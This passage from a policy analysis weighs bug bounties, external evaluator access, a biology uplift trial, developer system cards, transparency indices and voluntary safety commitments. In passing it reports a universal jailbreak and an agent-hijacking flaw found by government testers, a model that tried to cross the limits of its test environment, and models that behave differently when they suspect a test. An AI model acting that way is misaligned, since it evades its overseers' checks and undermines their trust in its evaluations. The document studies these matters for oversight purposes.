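| xAI | Not stated | Up to $20,000, but unsafe model behavior does not qualify |
| Z.ai | None | No public program |
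| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | No public mention | No public program |

Bounties cover unsafe behavior best at the companies that already do the most testing. The Anthropic and OpenAI programs require participants to keep their findings confidential. Confidentiality is sensible for a method that gets a model to help with pathogens, but it means the public cannot tell how many testers succeeded or how long the company took to respond. Google lets researchers decide when to publish but expects advance notice.

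### Deeper access for evaluators

Outside evaluators whom a company invites in can test a model before release, but their results depend on what the company lets them see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access:

- At the first level, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, and they receive minimal information about it.
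- At the second, they can also see some of the model's internal workings and receive substantial information about its training and safeguards.
- At the third, they have full access to those workings, can retrain the model to draw out hidden abilities, and receive comprehensive information.

Giving evaluators more access to a model reduces the chance that they miss a dangerous capability. A model may refuse to answer a question about pathogens even though it could answer it, and an evaluator who can only ask questions might conclude that it lacks the capability. But deeper access can leak trade secrets or reveal how to defeat a safeguard. Charnock and his co-authors think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms. They concede that some of the newer technical tools are not yet efficient enough to use widely.

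Time is often the tightest limit on evaluators. Reportedly, they typically get days rather than weeks, and Britain's AISI and Apollo Research, an independent testing group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. By mid-2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each given at least one evaluator more than two weeks. That is an improvement, but these were the longest tests at each company, and others may have been much shorter.

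The companies also control what the public learns. OpenAI ultimately decides what its published account of a model includes about outside tests, and evaluators need its approval to publish the results of pre-release tests. It also pays some evaluators, though it says payment never depends on the result.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an existing one or no evaluator is available. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a way to comply with a binding law, so if it improved evaluators' access, that would partly be evidence for regulation.

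### The biology trial

Even a well-designed study of a frontier AI risk can leave the main question open. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run in the summer of 2025, of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work of the kind needed to build a virus. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

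The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Other results favored AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks in the full study, and 69 percent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group completed the step. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

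Too few people finished for the trial to show whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for 19 percent to finish without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual completion rate, they calculate, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A government that wanted a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent would need roughly 350 people in each group. If officials had agreed in advance to require safeguards when AI doubled novices' success, and to treat an unclear result as crossing that threshold, this trial would have triggered the requirement.

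GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the newest models in the trial, became available only during its second half. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer tools make fewer errors with genetic sequences and users are getting better at asking for help. However, the trial supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The models also had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so the trial provides little evidence of how much the public versions would have helped.

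The participants finished in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026. Nobody appears to have published a trial of similar size using 2026 models. A developer could cite this trial as a reason to relax its safeguards or to keep them until a larger trial is complete, but the trial does not require it to do either.

The trial also had some ties to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers set up, helped fund it and had a seat on the advisory board that authorized publication. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure before they began, which makes it harder to adjust the results afterward.

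### Flaws that developers fixed

Some findings lead quickly to changes. OpenAI and Anthropic let government researchers test their models, and CyberScoop reported that the researchers found a range of previously unknown weaknesses and attack methods. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of a session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that it had redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak.

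These cases show that a developer will act on outside research without a legal duty, at least when the fix takes little time or money and the flaw threatens its own customers. A finding that required a six-month delay would be a harder test. The cases also come from the companies' own accounts, and companies have little reason to publicize findings they decided not to act on.

### Government testers without the power to compel

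AISI and CAISI have access to more information than most university researchers. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards and unpublished details of how it monitors requests about biology. Neither AISI nor CAISI had financial ties to OpenAI. Unlike universities, government testers can also draw on secret intelligence about what attackers are planning.

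The developer decides whether outside testers get access, for how long and to which version of the model. A British MP said AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reports that outside testers finished their work on that model only after OpenAI had put it into broad use inside the company. Risks from internal use, such as a model escaping its test environment, could therefore have arisen before the testers reported. Government testers also sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private, so outsiders cannot always tell whether a developer followed their advice.

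Other parts of government may have the power that testers lack. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. The order shows that a government can stop a model under existing law, but export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign adversaries and don't cover every domestic risk. Britain's testers have no equivalent power over an American developer.

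### Whether research can replace rules

The case for relying on research is that it can adapt to each new model, while a rule may require outdated tests. Good findings also strengthen every other non-regulatory response, because customers, insurers and courts need to know which models are dangerous. If developers fix serious flaws within a day of hearing about them, a law requiring them to do so would add little.

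The main reply is that findings often arrive after release. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose outside testers take an average of one month to find a flaw, attackers take an average of six, and the developer needs a month to fix it. If both sides search at constant rates and start at release, the chance that the developer fixes the flaw before attackers find it is

a / (a + b) × e^(−bf)

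where a is the testers' monthly rate of discovery (1), b is the attackers' (1/6) and f is the time needed for the repair (1 month). The result is about 73 percent. The other rows below use the same invented figures and assume that attackers can begin only at release.

| When outside testing starts | Chance of a fix before attackers find the flaw |
|---|---|
| Three months before release | 98% |
| Two weeks before release | 79% |
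| At release | 73% |
| Three months after release | 44% |

Two weeks of early access is only slightly better than none, because the repair alone takes a month. A three-month delay, perhaps while researchers negotiate for permission, does much more damage. More funding could speed up testing, but it would not shorten the wait for access or the time the repair takes.

The figures also assume that the developer always makes the repair. If it did so half the time, every percentage in the table would be halved. For a model with public weights, only a repair before release would count. The chance of such a repair would be about 86 percent with three months of early testing and zero with two weeks.

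Outside research is most likely to be enough without regulation when the developer welcomes testers, controls the model after release and would itself be harmed by the flaws they find. Its coverage is incomplete, since several developers have no public record of outside testing, and it can be too slow, since a model can be out of date before a careful trial is finished. A rule could require developers to give testers access and respond to their findings by a deadline, but testers would still need the money and skill to find flaws.

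## Published risk reports

Outside testers see only what a developer shows them, so most of what the public knows about a closed model's dangers comes from the developer. A risk report is a developer's published account of a model's dangers, the safeguards against them and the remaining risk. Developers usually publish one with each major model and call it a system card or model card. Anthropic also occasionally publishes a longer document covering several of its models.

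### What a risk report contains

A complete report has five parts:

1. The threat, meaning who or what could cause the harm and how. One example is a person with basic training who uses the model to make a known pathogen.
2. Capability tests, which measure whether the model could contribute to that harm.
3. Safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and limits on who may use the model.
4. The remaining risk after the safeguards take effect.
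5. The decision to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

The fourth part is the hardest to write because it requires a judgment about events that have never happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its assessment of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, into eight claims. Two of these are that severe misalignment running through a model's behavior without Anthropic's knowledge is "very unlikely", and that any catastrophic harm it caused is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

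Readers can take these words in very different ways. Someone who reads them as 5 percent and 60 percent would conclude that a 2 percent chance of catastrophe remains (5% × 40%), while someone who reads them as 1 percent and 80 percent would conclude that 0.2 percent remains (1% × 20%). If these are yearly risks, the first is about six times the break-even probability of 0.33 percent in the earlier cost table, and the second is below it.

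Anthropic also lists reasons it might be wrong. Its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, their abilities might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognize tests more often than it thinks. The document includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors in the reasoning but should not count as an independent check.

### The system card for Claude Opus 5.5

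Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and its system card on September 22, 2026. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. This judgment rests mostly on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to rule out CB-2 for that model. Anthropic therefore released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as its recent Fable models.

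Comparing a model with its predecessor is sensible when the two are only weeks apart, but it can hide gradual change. If a model had six successors, each 10 percent more capable than the one before, the last would be 77 percent more capable than the original, although no single step looked large.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates catastrophic misalignment risk as "low", which is worse than the rating earlier in the year. In February, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and in July its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still cited a "very low" rating for alignment risk. Anthropic explained the change by saying it had become more uncertain after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Its planned alignment tests had not led it to expect those incidents.

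Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in the card. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack. The company still routes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

Anthropic's card includes some unflattering results. In tests as an agent, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In long conversations, it handled questions about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. Reporting such results makes the card more credible, though outsiders still cannot check most of its important claims.

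| Claim about Opus 5.5 | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| It performs well on public benchmarks | Yes, by running the same tests on the public model |
| Anthropic has found no critical way around its cyber safeguards | Partly. Outsiders can look for one, but cannot see everything Anthropic found |
| It has reached CB-1 | Partly. The safeguards block many of the questions a tester would need to ask |
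| It has not reached CB-2 | No. This requires a version without safeguards and Anthropic's judgment of which weaknesses matter |
| AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's research | Partly. Invited testers can measure the model, but Anthropic holds the internal data |
| It tried to cross the limits of its test environment about 85 percent less often than Opus 5 | No. Anthropic ran the scenarios and holds the records |
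| The risk of catastrophic misalignment is low | Partly. Readers can examine the published argument, but not the redacted evidence |

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined the claim about research by using five tasks to judge whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's work (METR, 2026). It had access to the model for 10 business days. Anthropic did not pay for the evaluation, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

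METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. But METR wrote that it had not tried to verify whether the model met any of Anthropic's thresholds and had not assessed the model's alignment. A reader who learns only that METR tested Opus 5.5 before release could easily assume that METR endorsed the "low" rating, which it did not examine.

### How a report can lower risk

A published report lowers risk only if the developer looks for the danger and accurately discloses what it finds. Someone able to judge the findings must also read them, and the developer must face a consequence if the findings are bad.

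Suppose each of these four steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. A danger would then lead to action only about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). Perfect disclosure would raise that to about 51 percent (0.8³), because the other three steps could still fail.

A developer can miss a risk because it didn't test for it or because its tests are no longer useful. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself. In one, a version trained only to be helpful planned and ran a simulated influence campaign, and its score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk from manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models had begun to score near the test's maximum and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to distrust the test and to build a better one quickly, since a developer that can dismiss every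 high score will never conclude that its models have crossed the threshold it set.

Developers can publish inaccurate information even when they mean well. Anthropic first wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that the only questions it had trained the model on from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, were the public training questions. It later corrected this, because it had also trained on public test questions. The mistake did not invalidate the published scores, which came from a separate set of questions that Anthropic had not used in training. But outsiders could hardly have discovered the mistake without the company's help.

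Companies publish some reports late or never. Anthropic had promised a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it published the report on February 10, 2026, at least four days after the card itself. On the same day, it corrected its description of the promise, which applied only to future "frontier" models more capable than Opus 4.5. The word "frontier" matters because Anthropic decides which models qualify.

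Other developers have been slower. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A late report is most harmful when the developer has already published the model's weights.

Even a prompt and accurate report needs readers who can assess it. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 card three weeks later and another for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 by mid-November. Few people outside the industry have the expertise and time to read three such documents in under three months, and a shorter card would give them less information to assess.

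The last step, in which the evidence leads to a consequence, is the weakest. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on the day it published the evidence, so public criticism could not affect the decision to release it. Anthropic's own findings did lead it to add safeguards to a model that had reached CB-1, but the company chose that response and could change it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

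Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers' openness since 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each for whether a developer discloses a particular piece of information, such as the wages it pays people who prepare its training data. The average score rose and then fell.

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score out of 100 |
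|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public material | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Developers submitted reports | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports and researchers prepared six | 40 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same indicators as the 2023 edition, so the 21-point rise in six months was probably real, although it partly reflects the change from searching for information to asking companies for it. That is encouraging, since it suggests that companies will disclose some things simply because someone asks.

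The later fall is harder to interpret because the 2025 edition had stricter indicators and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). If those four had averaged 20 points (an invented figure), the other nine would have averaged about 49, and adding the newcomers would account for half of the fall. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* describes the fall as a collapse in which leading laboratories increasingly withhold information. Companies may well have become more secretive, but we cannot tell by how much from the two averages.

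A high score also does not mean that risk is low. IBM came first in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney came last, according to a summary of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. IBM's Granite 3.3 was much less capable than the leading models of the time, so it was probably less dangerous regardless of how transparent IBM was. Midjourney makes images, and its low score does not make it more likely than a leading chatbot to help someone build a weapon. A developer can also earn points for disclosing a bad practice, as with legal protection for testers.

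### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, tries to grade safety itself. For its July 2026 assessment, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a voluntary survey of the companies. One area, existential safety, covers whether a company is prepared to keep control of far more capable systems.

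| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
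| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | F |

Every company did better on information sharing than on existential safety. Anthropic, for example, earned a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. The reviewers found the industry's attempts at existential safety "entirely inadequate", so the companies with the best reports were describing protections that the reviewers thought too weak.

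Small changes in the letter grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the boundary. The grades also depend on who awards them. The panel included the president of Encode, an advocacy group. A panel drawn from industry might have been more generous. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

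The index has nevertheless produced information. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition. There is less evidence that low grades change behavior. Meta improved from D to D+ by the summer, but xAI and DeepSeek each fell from D to F.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

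Governments have also tried to organize voluntary reporting. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under the Hiroshima AI Process. It then asked the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to monitor whether companies follow the code (*Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting*, 2024). After a pilot with 20 organizations in 10 countries, the OECD launched its reporting framework in February 2025.

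Organizations answer a standard set of questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that promised to take part in the first round. The OECD published reports from 19 organizations in that round, according to its *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and Perset and Fialho Esposito later analyzed submissions from 20.

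Unlike system cards, these reports cover an organization's general practices. Readers can learn from them that a company tests for biological risks, but the result for a particular model belongs in its system card. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD stresses that listing a company is not an endorsement or certification. It encourages companies to update their reports every year, but they are not required to.

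Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) assessed the first round for Brookings and found that companies benefited, both internally and externally, from documenting their practices. They also described the framework as broadly flexible. Flexibility makes it easier for different kinds of company to take part, but probably also makes their answers harder to compare.

In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the reporting framework, which it says is designed to attract small and medium-sized enterprises in particular (OECD, 2026). That will bring in more reports but add little coverage of frontier risks, because small firms rarely build the most capable models. The framework is therefore more useful for spreading good practice than for showing officials that a risk is under control.

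### Selective disclosure

Developers choose what goes into their reports, and some include more detail than others. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called OpenAI's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. These differences can put more candid developers at a disadvantage. For example, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than its other models, and critics can quote that. A competitor that never published such a comparison would escape the criticism.

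In *Both Columns, One Vendor*, Maier (2026) objects that even a clear and specific announcement can be impossible to check. His example is Anthropic's launch page for Opus 5.5, which compares the model with an earlier one from the company. He objects that the company decides what customers are allowed to observe, but does not accuse it of dishonesty. His objection is too strong for results on public benchmarks, which other people can reproduce, but it fits the claims about weapons and misalignment well.

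### Thresholds that developers set themselves

A developer that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic's August report records new versions of its thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. Revising a threshold can improve it, especially if the old one was vague. But a reader who sees that two models fell short of CB-2 has to check whether CB-2 meant the same thing each time.

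Deciding whether Mythos 5.2 had reached the CB-2 threshold depended heavily on judgment. In biological tests, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with that conclusion but wanted to know what higher figure would have changed it. Without such a figure, nobody can predict when Anthropic would say that a model had crossed the threshold, or show afterward that it should have said so.

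Thezvi disagreed with Anthropic about automated research. Days before Anthropic published the card, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. Anthropic had treated a sustained doubling as a relevant threshold in the Opus 5.5 card. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model from the one Anthropic was releasing, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close. An estimate of 1.9 is compatible with Anthropic's claim that AI has not doubled the pace of research, but the upper end of the range is well above two, so he is right that nobody could make the claim with confidence. Whether the threshold counts as crossed then depends on who bears the burden of proof, which Anthropic also decides for now.

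### Tests that models recognize as tests

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Opus 5.5 had the best results so far on Anthropic's main alignment test, which simulates nearly 2,000 situations. But Anthropic acknowledged that the model often seems to suspect it is being tested, which makes its behavior in real situations harder to predict, according to Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026).

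Anthropic measures this by examining the model's internal workings during the test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that suspicion of a test appeared to influence a particular choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the figures:

| Model | Share of test runs in which suspicion influenced a choice |
|---|---|
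| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure the problem, but finds the wording of the results confusing. The more important complaint is that the card for Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of how suspicion changes the model's behavior.

That effect could be modest or very large. Suppose Opus 5.5 would misbehave in 1 percent of all situations if it never suspected a test, but it suspects one in 36 percent of runs and behaves perfectly in those. If those runs are otherwise typical, the test would show misbehavior in 0.64 percent of runs and understate the true rate by about a third. If the model suspected a test in most of the situations where it would otherwise misbehave, the test might show almost no misbehavior.

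### What officials gain from reports

Supporters of published reports can accept all these objections and still want the reports. A report creates a record that people can use to criticize its author, and a company that publishes nothing avoids that kind of criticism. Outsiders would not know that Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk went from "very low" to "low" if the company had not published both ratings. Because Anthropic had reported the same measure for several models, cheema could show that they increasingly act on a suspicion of being tested.

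Comparing one company's reports over time is usually more reliable than comparing reports from different companies, because companies use different tests and thresholds. Officials could ask developers to agree on a few common measures, including how often testers defeat the safeguards and how the model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested. Developers could do this without a new law, and a refusal would help officials judge whether voluntary measures are enough.

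Existing reports also make later rules easier to write, since lawmakers can see what developers can already measure and how much detail they can safely publish. This has partly happened. Anthropic engaged outside evaluators for Mythos 5.1 under a framework it also uses to comply with disclosure laws in California and the European Union. Its recent system cards are therefore mixed evidence for the voluntary approach, because outsiders cannot tell which parts it would still publish if no law applied.

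## The record of voluntary commitments

Developers decide what goes in their risk reports, so outsiders struggle to tell what is missing. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law compels a company to make. It gives outsiders a fixed text to compare with the company's conduct. Governments have collected such promises from AI companies since 2023.

| Commitment | Companies | Main promises | Who checks |
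|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 15 in 2023, and Apple in 2024 | Test models, share information about risks, protect model weights, report publicly | No outside body |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 16 at the summit | Publish a safety framework, and stop work on a model if its risks stay unacceptable | No outside body |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Set up internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor that the company hires |

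### The White House commitments of 2023

Under the 2023 commitments, companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect their models' weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people identify AI-made audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies said they intended to keep these eight promises until regulations on the same issues came into force, so they did not present the promises as a permanent substitute for law.

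The text left much open to interpretation. The version that seven companies signed in July covered only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". If "current" meant the frontier at the time of each release, the commitments did not cover a company's new model if it was less powerful than the leading models. The version that eight more companies signed in September compared a new model with the company's own best model.

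Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, measured how well the companies had kept their promises. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, agreeing 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so this agreement is only moderate, which the team attributed largely to the vague wording of the promises.

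The average score was 52 percent in the version of the paper that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025 and 53 percent in another version. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies make no such content, and most earned the points automatically |
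| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they share non-public information with government |
| Testing for dangers | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk named in the promise |
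| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or 11 companies scored zero |

The overall average slightly overstates the companies' performance because the promise with the highest score did not apply to half of them. Without that promise, the average falls to about 47 percent.

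The two figures for model weights come from an inconsistency in the paper, but the average score is low in both cases. The abstract gives an average of 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero, and the introduction lists Palantir as one of the 11. The detailed scores give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23 percent and leaves ten companies at zero.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and her co-authors gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, and only the promise on public reporting obliged a company to publish anything. A company could protect its weights well but not disclose how, to avoid helping thieves. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rewards, which work only if people know about them.

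High scores also have limits, because the team gave credit for a minimum effort even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation. The study is therefore better evidence of whether the promises can be verified than of whether companies kept them. It also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because it lacks a comparison with companies that didn't sign, the kind of comparison that exposed Responsible Care's failings.

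### Early and late signatories

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. Both groups signed more than 15 months before the scoring, so the two-month head start probably explains little. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fit the first group's business better than the second's.

Signing early seems to matter less than being a large developer with a safety staff and a habit of publishing. Inflection signed in July but scored 37 percent, level with the weakest of the September group. The other six July signatories all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' trade association, and averaged 74 percent. The ten companies outside the forum averaged 41 percent.

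Some companies also scored low because the promises did not suit their business. A company that mostly builds products on other developers' models has few weights to protect. The six forum members matter most for frontier risks, and they scored considerably better than the headline average. But four of the six published no adequate evidence that they shared non-public information with the government, which would need it to judge whether the promises were working.

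Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported shortfalls before this study appeared. Several people told the newsletter that the commitments were still a good first step, because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. That is a reasonable defense of the 2023 promises as an experiment, though it is weakened by the White House's failure to set up a way to record the results.

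### Delivery on the Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to define unacceptable levels of risk for their most capable models and to plan safeguards to keep the models below those levels. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they also committed not to develop models that fail to meet these standards. Tech Monitor reported that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, welcomed the agreement but said that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

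The easiest promise to check was that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's 2025 list of published frameworks included 12 companies, ten of them from the original 16 signatories. The six missing signatories were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which it finalized in August. Ten of 16 is a fair result for an agreement without penalties. But Mistral and Zhipu were among the companies most likely to release powerful models openly, as were DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed at the summit.

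A company may publish a framework and not follow it. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* notes that an internal council reviews how Google DeepMind implements its framework, and asks how the public could verify the result. It also treats the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card as a breach of Google's promise to report publicly. Google published the card later, so whether this was a breach depends on whether the promise covered experimental releases and how soon a report was due. If a promise specifies neither, it is hard to establish that a company broke it.

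The promise to stop is even harder to test because each company sets its own threshold. A company that never stops may have safe models or a lenient threshold. Officials could learn more by asking each signatory what result would have made it stop its latest model. If a company could not answer, its framework would have no effective threshold.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a promise of this kind before Seoul, in its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, drops the promise to pause and relies instead on roadmaps of planned safety work and published risk reports. Under this version, Anthropic would continue development even without adequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

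Anthropic's main reason was competition. Besides Kaplan's point that one developer's pause does not make the world safer, the company argued that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also deserves some credit for announcing the change, since a company that wanted to avoid criticism could have kept the promise on paper and interpreted it loosely.

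The main criticism is that a promise to pause is valuable only because it applies when a developer has strong reasons not to pause. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that competition makes safety decisions under self-regulation "reactive and strategic", and that competing laboratories should not have the discretion to abandon vital safeguards. The new condition also depends on Anthropic's own judgment of its lead. When several developers are close together, competition is likely to be fiercest, but none of them has a significant lead, so none would have to pause under this condition.

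Developers may still pause without having promised to, as OpenAI did with some of its training in 2026. Officials can count such a pause as evidence of good judgment in that case, but they cannot plan around voluntary pauses because nobody knows what would trigger the next one.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several developers, including Anthropic, have frameworks with clauses that allow them to relax their safeguards depending on what others do. The clauses differ in how much they require before a company can do so.

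| Framework | Effect of competitors' conduct |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | It could lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, but had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | It has no commitment to pause unless it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | It can adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after confirming the change, announcing it and judging that severe risk would not rise meaningfully |
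| Google DeepMind, February 2025 version | Its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 version | A model reaches the highest threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so an equally capable rival model could keep it below |

OpenAI's clause is the most demanding, because OpenAI has to announce the change. Google DeepMind's is the loosest. Meta's has a similar effect even though it doesn't mention competitors' safeguards, because the second company to build a dangerous model could argue that its model adds nothing unique.

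These clauses rest on the idea that one more unsafe model adds little danger once another is available. That is true if the two models offer the same help. But suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of success with one unguarded model and, after failing, an independent 10 percent chance with another. The second model then raises the attacker's overall chance from 10 to 19 percent, almost as large an increase as the first one caused. Real models probably fall between these cases, and the company that wants to relax its safeguards is the one that estimates where.

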